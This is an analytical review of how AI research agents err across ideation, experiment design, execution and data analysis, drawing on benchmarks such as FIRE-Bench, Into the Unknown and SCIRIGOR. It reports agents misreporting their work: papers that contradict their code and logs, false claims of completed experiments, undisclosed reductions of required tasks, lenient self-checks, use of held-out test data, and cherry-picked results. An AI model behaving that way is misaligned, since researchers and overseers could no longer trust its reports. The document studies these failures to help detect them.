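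One of these was a proposal for estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answers. It matched a 2023 paper part by part, but it called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had not noticed the match. A search using the proposal's vocabulary would probably miss the earlier paper.

The agent's own novelty check searched an academic database in up to ten rounds, picked the ten most similar papers and compared each with the proposal. This check removed only about 1% of proposals, and the documents that scored 5 had all passed such a check. To find out why, Gupta and Pruthi had a model write disguised copies of 480 published papers. Two language models recognised about 89% of the copies when given the originals, but 51% and 69% when they had to find the originals first. The plagiarism service Turnitin and the academic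 search system OpenScholar, tested on 36 copies, detected none. The models are fairly good at recognising that two papers describe the same method, and much worse at finding the second paper. Every item was a copy, so the test did not measure how often the same tools would flag an original idea.

The 24% figure is also uncertain. The experts knew they were looking for reused ideas, which may have led them to overcount, and in four cases the source paper's authors lowered the score by two points or more. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and could have missed sources. Most importantly, they didn't check human proposals with the same suspicion, so the study can't show that AI systems reuse ideas more often than people do. All the topics were in NLP, and the model is two years old.

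If nobody catches a reused idea, researchers may run an experiment whose result is already published. Repeating the experiment can still be useful if the paper presents it as a repetition. If the paper presents it as a discovery, it denies credit to the people who had the idea first, and readers may count one finding as two. A later AI review may not help much. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do.

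### Choosing a hypothesis

A new idea can still be a bad one. The easiest check is to ask an expert or an AI judge, and the best evidence on how reliable their opinions are comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a follow-up to the NLP study. Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out, within topics they preferred. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and AI had generated 24, but the researchers did not know which kind they had. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, wrote a short paper and handed over their code. A panel of 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

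| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The results are therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas beforehand, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

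Reviewers who saw only the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Once there were results, reviewers could see, for example, that one AI-proposed method did little better than a simple prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which few had mentioned before. Six other AI ideas called for human evaluators, but the researchers who carried them out switched to automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the conclusion.

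The fall in novelty is harder to explain, since testing an idea does not make it less new. Perhaps the first reviewers missed earlier work, as Gupta and Pruthi's results suggest, or perhaps reviewers apply a stricter standard to a finished paper. Selection may also have played a part. The agent produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which about 200 remained after it removed near-duplicates, and the study used the ones that an AI ranker or a researcher liked best. Choosing the most attractive of 200 ideas favours those that look better than they are, whereas each human expert wrote only one idea.

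Proposals from newer models score better on paper, but the follow-up study calls such scores into question. Liu and colleagues reported that their system scored 5% to 6% higher than agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 on 277 research problems. The AI judge that scored the proposals was Qwen3.6-27B, the model their own system runs on, and nobody carried the proposals out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can favour their own output, and say they validated the scores through cross-evaluation and manual annotation. They say they did not run the experiments because execution is expensive and the results would depend on the implementer's skill as well as the quality of the idea.

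Agents that can run their own experiments lower the expense of testing ideas. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) summarises later work by Si and others, in which automated experiments on language-model training guided the search for ideas and led to better results than the baselines. However, training a model to seek good experimental results made its ideas less varied.

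Automated testing also introduces a new error, because the agent may end up testing a different idea from the one proposed. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that refined 40 ideas, ran small experiments and wrote reports. Two of the ten ideas from Claude were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but eight of the ten final reports were. Someone who read only the report would conclude that the original idea had been tested. Comparing the report with the original proposal would reveal the change and takes only a few minutes.

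In other fields, the ideas may be weak even in finished papers. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated and human economics papers and finds a gap of 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and 0.90 in execution quality. Better checks on code and statistics would not narrow the gap in idea quality.

### Hypotheses that nobody tests

If an agent picks a bad hypothesis and tests it properly, it wastes one experiment and finds out that the idea failed. Discarding a good hypothesis is an error that is almost never detected, because no experiment is run that could reveal it and often nobody knows there was a choice.

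Suppose an agent has 200 ideas, of which 20 would work, and a ranker selects 20 for testing. Six of those work and 14 fail. At 100 hours per experiment, the failures take 1,400 hours, and everyone can see them. The other 14 good ideas are among the 180 that the ranker rejected. The laboratory could test a random tenth of the rejects to find out how many good ideas it is losing, but this would take another 1,800 hours and turn up one or two good ideas on average, too few for a precise estimate. Most laboratories would skip this test and continue to judge the ranker only by its selections.

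The NLP studies give some reason to worry that good ideas are among those rejected. Si and colleagues tested their ranker on pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, and it picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When one of the researchers chose 49 ideas by hand from the agent's output, only 17 were also among the ranker's 49. In the follow-up, scores before the experiments mostly correlated only weakly with scores afterwards, and for the AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. But all the AI ideas in that study had already passed selection. Nobody tested the ideas the ranker had put at the bottom, and they may well have been worse.

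A good hypothesis can also fail because the agent tested it badly. In the benchmark from Lee, Kim and colleagues' *Into the Unknown* (2026), which Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed, scientists supplied research directions they considered worth publishing if carried out well. None of the agents' papers met all the scientists' conditions. A negative result from such an agent is weak evidence against the hypothesis, but it may still lead the next person to drop it.

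The number of ideas worth testing depends on the cost of each test. A hypothesis with a 5% chance of success is worth testing if success would be worth more than 20 times the cost of the experiment. That threshold is $2,000 for a computer experiment that costs $100, and $20 million for a laboratory study that costs $1 million, which is within the range Freedman and colleagues give for repeating academic work before clinical studies. Clinical trials also expose patients to treatments that may not work. Strict selection makes sense for such expensive or risky tests, even though it rejects more good ideas. A careful literature search is also more valuable for them, because a day of reading costs much less than the test. Strict selection is harder to justify in computational work. An agent that can run a small pilot overnight should probably try some low-ranked ideas and record why it rejected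 the rest.

### Badly framed questions

Some hypotheses are testable and even true, but answer the wrong question. Suppose growers need to detect leaf disease before it is visible, but an AI agent asks which training order works best on photographs of visibly diseased leaves. The code may be correct, every number may trace back to a run, and another team may get the same result, but none of these checks tests whether the agent asked the right question. An unsuitable benchmark can lead to a similar error.

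Current evaluations of research agents can't measure how often an agent asks the wrong question, because the agent doesn't choose the question. Liu and colleagues give every system the problem and the shortcoming of existing solutions, then score the solution it proposes. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, scientists choose the direction. Both designs make grading easier.

The easiest check is to ask, before any experiment, what each possible result would change and for whom. Liu and colleagues' system does part of this by requiring each proposal to state its predictions and the results that would refute them. A proposal can meet that requirement and still be useless. No amount of work on the code would expose the problem in the leaf project, but a ten-minute conversation with a grower probably would.

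## Errors in designing and running experiments

After choosing a hypothesis, an agent plans an experiment, writes the code, runs it and records what happened. Each step can fail visibly or contain a silent error. The table gives possible examples from the leaf project.

| Step | Visible failure | Silent error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The plan names a dataset that nobody can download | The new method also uses a larger model, so either change could explain a gain | Asking what else differs between the two versions |
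| Code | A misspelled file name crashes the program | The agent tunes the new method and leaves the baseline on default settings | Comparing the two sets of settings line by line |
| Run | The computer runs out of memory | Two of the ten training runs never start, and the averages use eight | Counting the outputs against the plan |
| Record | The results file is empty | A later attempt overwrites the scores of an earlier one | Comparing the dates of the code and the results |

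Agents already cope well with many visible failures. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave agents computers that lacked some of the software they needed, and found from the logs that the agents could install it themselves.

### Flawed designs

FIRE-Bench tests whether agents can design an experiment that leads to a known result. Wang and colleagues took 30 published studies of how language models behave. They gave each agent the research question, the data and the measure of success, but withheld the original design and the conclusion. Each of the four agents attempted every question three times. An automated grader split each agent's conclusion into individual claims and compared them with the published findings.

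The score, called F1, combines the share of an agent's claims that were right with the share of the published findings it recovered. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100. Most of the runs date from August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the study's analysis of where the errors began is still useful.

For each finding that an agent missed, a language model read the agent's log and the original paper and named the type of error behind it. Wang and colleagues reviewed its answers. On the project's website, Wang and colleagues give the share of errors at each stage:

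| Stage | Typical errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent leaves out an essential control, uses another method, or answers a different question | 73.6% |
| Implementation | The code is unsound, for example because it fails to extract the answers it is supposed to score | 3.0% |
| Execution | The agent tests very few samples, stops before running the experiment, or never stops | 5.6% |
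| Analysis | The agent runs the right experiment but misses a trend or claims too much | 17.8% |

The full list of categories also includes system faults, such as timeouts and missing access keys.

Planning errors have a large share partly because of how the study counted them. The language model was instructed to look for a planning error before it considered a failure of analysis, so a run with both would probably count under planning. The category also includes any method that differs from the original, even if it is sound. This second problem seems small. Wang and colleagues found that only 4.5% to 10.9% of each agent's incorrect claims were plausible alternatives to the published finding. Most of the others contradicted the finding or did not address the question.

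The proportions also depend on the kind of research. The 30 core studies need little computing. In a smaller set of neural network studies, which need more, one agent exceeded its time budget on three of five tasks, and the main source of failure shifted from planning to implementation and execution.

One of the 30 studies gives an example of a planning error. It tested whether the model GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for patients of some races. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the patients' notes, added back a single label, and compared the predictions for notes that were otherwise identical. According to Wang and colleagues, all four agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's race. Two agents scored zero in all three attempts. An agent can make the same choice every time,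 so repeating a run is a poor check on its design.

The claim about all four agents may be too broad. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues reproduce an agent's final report on this question, in which the agent claims to have removed the racial clues first. Either the agent misdescribed its own work or at least one run did include the control, and a reader would need the code to tell which. The agent also disclosed that only 182 of GPT-3.5's 500 responses were usable. It still concluded that the model did not treat any racial group differently, although a test that loses 64% of its data can easily miss a real difference.

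A missing control is hard to find automatically because it creates no inconsistency in the files. Someone has to think of another explanation for the result and notice that the experiment cannot rule it out. As with the planning errors in Menzies and colleagues' software projects, it is better to do this early, when the correction means changing a few lines in the plan.

### Fifteen problems set by scientists

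The agents in FIRE-Bench had to design their own experiments. Lee and colleagues gave agents much more guidance in their benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, and still found errors in most of the work. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 unsolved problems that follow on from their own papers. The subjects include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and every problem can be studied on a computer. About half are explorations with no single score to improve. One of these is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless.

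Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a detailed description of the task. The agent had to return a new paper with its code and logs. The description listed every condition the work had to meet, and the agents had no time limit, so neither a hidden requirement nor a deadline could explain a failure. Whenever an agent stopped, Lee and colleagues restarted it and had it look for unfinished work, for up to five rounds.

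The papers had to meet three conditions:

- Integrity: the paper contains no fabrication and no claims that the logs and code cannot support.
- Completeness: the agent has handed over everything the task requires.
- Sufficiency: the results reach the standard that the scientist set.

An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, assessed each condition using a list of questions. It graded every paper four times, and a paper passed a question only if at least three of the four gradings agreed that it did. To meet a condition, a paper had to pass every question on the list.

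Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all three conditions. Only one paper was complete, and none reached the scientist's standard. On integrity, 114 papers failed, often for several reasons at once:

| Integrity failure | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper falsely claims that work was completed | 68 |
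| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the baseline's results | 15 |
| The code contains fixed results that the paper presents as computed | 2 |

In these papers, the agent misdescribed experiments it had run, or claimed extra experiments it never ran, far more often than it typed results directly into the code. Almost none of the papers relied on results entered that way. Some of the contradictory numbers may be genuine results from a different run. None of these errors stops a program, and many are visible only to someone who has the code and logs.

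The 23 cases involving held-out data are examples of data leakage, which Luo and colleagues did not find in their simpler task. In a longer project, an agent has many more chances to look at the test results and adjust its method.

GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, three older Claude models and three models with publicly available weights, did not pass on any. The judge also found no mismatch between paper and code in any of Astra's papers, and no numbers that contradicted the evidence. Yet only 4 of Astra's 15 papers came close to the scientist's standard, even with the requirement relaxed to 90% of the questions. If later models improve in the same way, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that comparing files cannot find, such as an experiment too weak to answer the question.

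The figure of 114 depends on a strict rule that a paper fails if it fails any integrity question, but this strictness does not explain most of the failures. If a paper needed to pass only 90% of the integrity questions, 31 papers would pass instead of 21, and the six weakest agents would still have no passing papers.

The judge is a bigger source of doubt. Lee and colleagues asked the original authors to read some of the agents' papers without telling them which agent had written each one. The judge agreed with all of the authors' assessments of whether a paper had achieved its goal. But nobody asked the authors to look for fabrication or compare the papers with the logs, so their agreement does not confirm the integrity verdicts. The judge was also the same model as the highest-scoring agent, and more papers passed when Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded with another model.

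Earlier agents had similar problems. In MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Hui Chen and others, agents proposed their own machine learning ideas and wrote full papers about them. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Chen's group found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of the tasks they gave to coding agents. That is close to the 84% of papers that failed the newer integrity check, but the two figures can't show whether agents have improved, because the newer tasks are different and papers can also fail the newer check for lesser faults. The gap between Astra and the older models on the same 15 problems is better evidence of progress.

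### The checker that missed four experiments

Lee and colleagues inspected the logs of 64 runs to find out why the agents did not catch these problems themselves. They found three behaviours, and a single run could show all of them. In 58 runs, the agent checked its own work too leniently, either treating a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement or accepting a result despite evidence against it. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote down the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

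These counts may not represent all nine agents equally. The paper says the 64 runs were drawn at random from 105, the number that seven agents would produce, but it also says the sample covers all nine.

The clearest example of a lenient check comes from Claude Fable 5's work on a quantum algorithm. The agent planned to test four families of kernels, a type of mathematical function that the algorithm uses, with a parameter set to 6 and then to 7. But when it wrote the launcher, the script that starts the experiments, it listed the four families only at setting 7, so the four experiments at setting 6 never started.

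The agent also wrote a program to check whether all the experiments had finished, but it copied the list of expected experiments from the launcher instead of the plan. All 41 experiments on that list had produced results, so the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete and that no outputs were missing. The agent trusted this report in its later reviews as well.

The checker would have detected a crash in any of the 41 runs. But it could not detect experiments missing from the launcher, however many times it was run, because it only compared the outputs with the launcher, and both were incomplete. To find the gap, someone had to compare the outputs with the plan, which was written before the mistake. Counting the combinations by hand would have taken about a minute.

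The same problem can arise whenever an agent derives a check from the work it is checking. In the leaf project, the agent might write a test that compares the number of training photographs with a number in its settings file. If the agent entered the wrong number, the code would load the wrong number of photographs and the test would still pass. A useful test would take the expected number from the original dataset.

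### Unfinished work and smaller tasks

An agent can also notice a problem without solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a new way to describe how atoms interact in metals. Its method beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it also needed too much data and performed worse on all three other metals it had to cover. The agent then wrote the paper and checked that its records were complete.

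Whether this counts as an error depends on what the paper claims. Lee and colleagues object to the agent's decision to stop, because the task had no time limit and the agent could have tried another approach. But an honest report that a method does not work is a negative result, and human researchers also have to stop at some point. The paper would mislead readers only if it hid the failures or presented the one favourable comparison as the main finding. The person who set the task still needs to know that the agent stopped early, because a complete set of records can easily be mistaken for a successful project.

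Replacing the required task with a smaller one is harder to notice. Suppose the leaf agent is told to train on 20,000 photographs and repeat each version five times, but to save time it uses 2,000 photographs and repeats each version twice. The code runs correctly and the numbers in the paper match the results, so a reader who hasn't seen the instructions will think the researcher wanted this study.

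A smaller experiment can be reasonable if the agent has a good reason and reports it. In FIRE-Bench, one agent studied whether language models improve their answers when they review them. It could query each model only 300 times, so it used 30 questions from each of three datasets, with one initial answer and two rounds of review, for a total of 270 queries per model. Because the agent disclosed the small sample, readers can take it into account when judging the results. For example, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 83% to 80% after the second review, a difference of one answer out of 30.

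A checker can't find an undisclosed reduction without a record of what the agent was supposed to do. Lee and colleagues required such records, including a dated plan written before the final experiments and a list of abandoned attempts, but 128 of the 135 submissions had some inadequate files or records. Poor records also make other errors harder to find, because nobody can tell whether the agent changed its plan after seeing the results. It is safest for the person or program that sets the task to keep a copy of the plan where the agent cannot edit it.

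More running time does not seem to help. When Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent, those that took longer did not meet more of the conditions. This is weak evidence about what extra time could achieve, since an agent may spend longer on harder problems. But it suggests that an agent with a faulty checker will not find its mistake just because it has time left.

### What a failed experiment costs

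Most computer experiments are cheap to repeat. In FIRE-Bench, the average task cost less than a dollar in language-model fees, whichever agent ran it. *Into the Unknown* needed more computing. The agents took 1,943 hours to produce the 135 papers, about 14.4 hours each, and for six of the problems they had a machine with eight powerful graphics processors. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, a 14.4-hour run on that machine would cost about $350. In the kernel study, the agent could have filled the gap with only four more experiments and some changes to the paper.

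Grading all the papers took 63 hours, or 28 minutes each. A check that adds about 3% to the running time is worthwhile even if it prevents only a few failed projects. However, the 63 hours do not include deciding what to check. An AI system drafted the task descriptions and grading questions, and the scientists then made 112 corrections to them. One correction changed a requirement for improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions to improvement on at least four. The benchmark used this preparation for nine agents, but preparing the checks for a single project could take longer than the experiment.

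In a physical laboratory, a failed experiment also uses up materials and instrument time. *Into the Unknown* and FIRE-Bench exclude physical experiments, so their error rates may not apply to them. A laboratory can buy new cells to replace contaminated ones like those in Freedman and colleagues' example, but it may be unable to get more of a tissue sample that came from one patient.

Automation can increase the loss from experimental errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which machines carry out physical experiments and software uses the results to choose the next experiments. An early example is Eve, a robot system that screens chemical compounds for possible drugs. These laboratories need fewer experiments when the measurements are right, but a wrong measurement affects both the data and the choice of what to test next. King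 names automated error as one of the risks of AI scientists.

Suppose a robot tests ten treatments a day on diseased plants and uses the results to choose the next day's treatments. On the third day, a worn pump starts delivering half the intended dose. The robot otherwise works normally, and nobody notices until the end of the twentieth day. By then it has tested 180 treatments at the wrong dose. Some of the data may be useful if someone can work out how much each plant received. But the robot has also spent 18 days moving away from treatments that might have worked at the full dose, and it cannot use the same plants again. In a computer simulation, the agent could correct the dose and restart from the third day.

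The more an experiment costs, the more it is worth spending to check it beforehand. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a setting is wrong, and a test beforehand would find 80% of such errors. If the plant trial costs $20,000, the test saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $800. For a computer experiment that costs $2, it saves an average of 8 cents. A researcher might therefore let an agent start a small computation without review, but have someone check the plan and calibrate the pump before the plant trial.

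Physical experiments also need different logs from computer experiments. In a computer experiment, a trace log can show exactly which command ran and what it returned. In the plant trial, the log might correctly show that the software told the pump to deliver 10 millilitres on all 18 days, but only a separate measurement, such as the weight of the container before and after, would show that 5 millilitres came out.

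## Errors in data analysis and interpretation

*SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses a published study of food-delivery workers to show how an agent can state a correct finding that its own analysis does not support. The study found that each worker completed on average 18.0% more orders during the lunch peak on days above 40 °C than on days around 20 °C (95% confidence interval 12.6% to 23.6%).

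The study's data files contain the estimate and both interval limits on a logarithmic scale. To report percentages, an analyst has to convert each of these three numbers, x, to 100 × (eˣ − 1). If an agent converts only the estimate, its results file will list a rise of 18.0 with an interval of about 0.119 to 0.212, and its figure will show the uncertainty band on the wrong scale. The agent may still write that orders rose by 18.0% (12.6% to 23.6%), so someone who reads only that sentence won't notice the error in the file and figure.

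In the results file, this mistake is easy to spot because 18.0 lies far outside the interval. It is harder to spot if the agent then multiplies the limits by 100 to make them look like percentages, because the resulting interval, 11.9% to 21.2%, looks sensible and contains 18.0%. For smaller effects, the two scales give almost the same numbers. On days of 35 to 36 °C, the study found a rise of 7.3%, with an interval of 4.8% to 9.7%, and the same mistake would give 4.7% to 9.3%.

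### From data to claim

An analyst usually chooses data, transforms it, fits a statistical model, obtains an estimate, draws a figure and writes a claim. Other cases from the same benchmark show that a wrong choice at any of these steps can produce a result that looks ordinary.

In one case, the task is to find how quickly the asteroid Didymos faded after an impact. The data file contains 27 brightness measurements, but the original study fitted its trend to only 21 of them. An agent that used all 27 would also get a fading rate in the same units and with as many decimal places, so the format of its answer would not show that it had used different data.

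The likely error in the heat study is in the transformation, while in a comparison of 32 language models it is in how the analysis combines the models. Twelve of the models belong to one family, and two other families have ten each. The original analysis compared models within each family and then gave the three families equal weight. An agent that pooled all 32 would give the largest family more influence, and its code would still run without errors.

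The estimate also has to measure the right quantity. Another study followed 37,648 preprints on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before journals publish them. Evolutionary biology had the highest share of preprints that later appeared in a journal (51.5%), while neuroscience had the highest number (2,608). An agent asked which field leads could reasonably name either, but a paper that reports the number as a rate is wrong.

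A figure can show the right curve with the wrong uncertainty band, as in the heat example. A correct figure can also lead to an unsupported claim. For example, almost none of the newest bioRxiv preprints had appeared in a journal, because journals had not had much time to review them. An agent could plot these numbers correctly but wrongly conclude that biologists' chances of publication had collapsed.

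It is similarly easy to read too much into a very small p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. In a study of 313 computer models of cancer patients, a score for apoptosis, a form of cell death, differed between low, intermediate and high grades of cancer, with a p-value of about 0.000003. But the score showed no clear trend from low to high grade, so the p-value does not support a claim that apoptosis rises with grade.

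None of these choices breaks a rule of the programming language, so they don't stop the program from running. Someone can notice the mistake only by knowing what the study was meant to measure and comparing the analysis with that.

### Tracing a claim back to its data

SCIRIGOR contains 100 cases from 27 published articles, in fields from economics to physics. Each case covers one figure or a few related panels. Liu, Nie and colleagues included a case only if the original researchers' code and data were public and reproduced the figure in two separate runs. The agent receives the question, the data and some background, but not the paper or its code. It must return a program, a file of numerical results, a figure and a list of separate claims.

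The evaluator runs the program and reconstructs what Liu, Nie and colleagues call an evidence graph, which shows how each claim depends on the data. One kind of path leads from the data through the transformation and the numerical result to the claim, and another leads to the claim through the figure. Human curators had approved at least one path of each kind in advance for each expected claim, with alternatives where more than one method was defensible.

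Every item on a path, whether a result or a link between two steps, gets a score s between 0 and 1. For a claim c, the score of the computational or the visual route is

S_route(c) = max over approved paths p of [min over items z in p of s(z)].

The score of the whole claim is

S(c) = min{S_comp(c), S_vis(c), F(c)},

where F(c) measures whether the claim itself matches the published finding.

A path's score is the minimum of its item scores. If an agent scores 1 on four of five items and 0 on the fifth, the transformation, the path scores 0 even though the average is 0.8, because the claim rests on a faulty transformation. A claim's score is the maximum across its approved paths, so agents aren't penalized for using a different valid method.

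Liu, Nie and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and settings. A case counted as a strict success if the program ran, every required claim had complete support, and the agent added no unsupported main claim. The best combination, GPT-5.5 at its highest tested effort setting, achieved this in 18.0% of cases and scored 62.6% on a softer measure that gives partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, had strict success in 13.0% of cases at best, though with 100 cases the difference could be due to chance. Four combinations had no strict successes. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than older models on the integrity checks in *Into the Unknown*.

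Ten of the configurations completed all 100 cases, which gives 1,000 runs. In the 936 runs without strict success, the evaluator recorded the earliest step that failed:

| Earliest failure | Share of unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|
| Data selection or transformation | 48.2% |
| Running the program or supplying the required files | 30.1% |
| Computing the results | 11.9% |
| Figure, claims or record of sources | 9.8% |

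As in FIRE-Bench, this way of counting is biased towards early stages. A run with a wrong transformation and an exaggerated claim counts only under transformation, so the last row does not measure how common bad claims are. Of the 718 runs where the program worked, 47.9% had claims that did not match the published finding, though many of these probably went wrong at an earlier stage.

The evaluator may also have been too strict about transformations. It judged the transformation unfaithful in 59.6% of the working runs but the results unfaithful in only 49.3%, so in at least a tenth of those runs it accepted the results but rejected the transformation. Some of those agents may have reached the right results by luck, and others may have used a sound method that the curators had not foreseen. Experts can review and approve such methods, but the published numbers do not show how many sound methods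 were still marked unfaithful.

GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to fully support its claims with correct numerical results when an analysis had more input files. It did so in 45.7% of cases with one file and 25.0% with five or more. Its score for the claims themselves fell much less, from 71.7% to 63.7%, so a reader who judged the analyses only by their conclusions would underestimate how much worse the ones with more files were.

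These errors are easy to fix if someone finds them early. Correcting the food-delivery interval takes one line of code and leaves the data intact. But a change in data selection can alter every later estimate and figure, so it makes sense to check the selection and transformation before reading the conclusions closely.

### Agreement among an agent's own results

Many readers check a paper by comparing its text with its tables, which finds some errors but provides almost no evidence that the results are right. In SCIRIGOR, claims agreed with the agent's own results in 91.8% of the runs with faithful results and 91.0% of the runs with unfaithful ones.

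Checking whether a run's claims agree with its results tells a reader almost nothing about whether the results are faithful. Results were faithful in 50.7% of the working runs. For a working run picked at random, that probability rises only to 50.9% if the claims and results agree. It falls to about 48% if they disagree, even though the disagreement is a real error in the write-up.

Comparing the figure with the results is more useful. The two agreed in 97.3% of runs with faithful results and 82.2% of runs with unfaithful ones. Agreement raises the probability of faithful results to 55%, and a mismatch lowers it to about 13%. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to look more closely, although most unfaithful results came with a matching figure.

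Agreement between an agent's claims and its results is weak evidence that the results are correct, because the agent writes the claims from the results. If it selected the wrong data, the wrong number appears in both. The completion checker in the kernel study failed for the same reason, since it compared the outputs with an incomplete launcher. Testing a result requires comparing it with something independent of it, such as a separate calculation from the original data.

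Consistency checks are still worth running on longer projects, where agents make more mistakes in the write-up. In *Into the Unknown*, most of the papers contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

### Choosing the best of several results

An agent can run every analysis correctly and still mislead readers through post-hoc selection, which means choosing what to report after seeing the results.

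Suppose the leaf agent tries several versions of easy-to-hard training, and none is better than the baseline. In the long run, every version would label 89% of photographs correctly. With 1,000 test photographs, chance typically moves a score up or down by about one percentage point. The agent reports only the highest-scoring version.

| Versions tried | Expected best score | Chance of at least one false positive |
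|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 90.2% | 23% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 40% |
| 20 | 90.9% | 64% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 99% |

The last column assumes a significance test with a 5% false positive rate. For 20 versions, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The best of the 20 would score about 90.9%, but would average 89% on fresh photographs. That 1.9-point difference is close to the two-point gain that the agent claimed in the leaf project. Running the best version's code again on the same photographs would give the same 90.9%.

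The figures in the table are for independent scores. Similar classifiers tend to get the same photographs wrong, so the real inflation is usually smaller for a given number of versions. But an agent can easily try enough extra versions to make up the difference.

Trying several versions and keeping the best is a normal part of machine learning, but it becomes a problem when the agent uses the same data to choose the best version and to report its score. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, choosing among eight attempts by their scores on separate development data raised the score on hidden test cases by 6.4 points over a random attempt. This gain is real because the hidden cases played no part in the choice. Choosing by the hidden score would have roughly doubled the gain, but some of the extra could be luck of the kind shown in the table.

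### What research agents choose to report

Luo and colleagues used a task they had invented, involving sequences of coloured shapes, to test how two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist, choose datasets, metrics and results.

In one test of dataset selection, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which varied in difficulty and had meaningless names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the order changed from run to run. The AI Scientist chose fairly evenly when it was not shown earlier results. When it could see the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. A paper based on these choices could make a method look better than it is, even if nobody intended that.

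In the test with reversed labels, a score far above 80% was meant to indicate data leakage. The AI Scientist scored between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs, it had made its own dataset or used only part of the one supplied, but had not leaked any test data, so someone who saw only the scores would have suspected the wrong error.

To study metric selection, Luo and colleagues supplied two equally valid metrics and reversed some test labels so that one gave a lower score than the other. When the prompt listed the shape-based metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. When the other metric came first, the system reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the higher-scoring one in the other three. Three runs are too few to establish that the system favours metrics with higher scores. The AI Scientist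 replaced both requested metrics with others, such as training loss, in 16 of its 40 runs. These results were not evidence of deliberate misuse.

Luo and colleagues did find post-hoc selection. Both systems have a component that compares finished experiments and chooses the most promising. They gave this component five candidates, ranked from best to worst by their scores on the training and validation data. In one condition, the test scores followed the same order. In the other, they reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else.

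| How often the system chose... | Test scores in the same order | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: the best candidate on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: the worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist: the best candidate on training and validation data | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist: the worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores clearly influenced the choice. The component should not have seen them at all, even if the reversed candidates were strange enough that an experimenter might reasonably suspect a fault on seeing excellent validation scores and terrible test scores. Developers can prevent this by withholding the test scores until the choice is final. Both systems date from 2025, and the results reflect how their developers built them as much as how the underlying models behave.

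Newer agents that decide what to submit can do the same thing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, an evaluation that Owen published with the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2026. The agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew. Without the selection that went beyond the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained. The numbers were real, so a search for invented data would have missed the problem.

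A user's request can encourage selective reporting. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88% of the time, compared with about 5% expected from a single analysis fixed in advance. An agent would reach these rates by running about 15 and 41 independent tests, respectively, and reporting the best result. The real number of tests may differ, because analyses of the same data overlap and the agents sometimes corrected for having run several.

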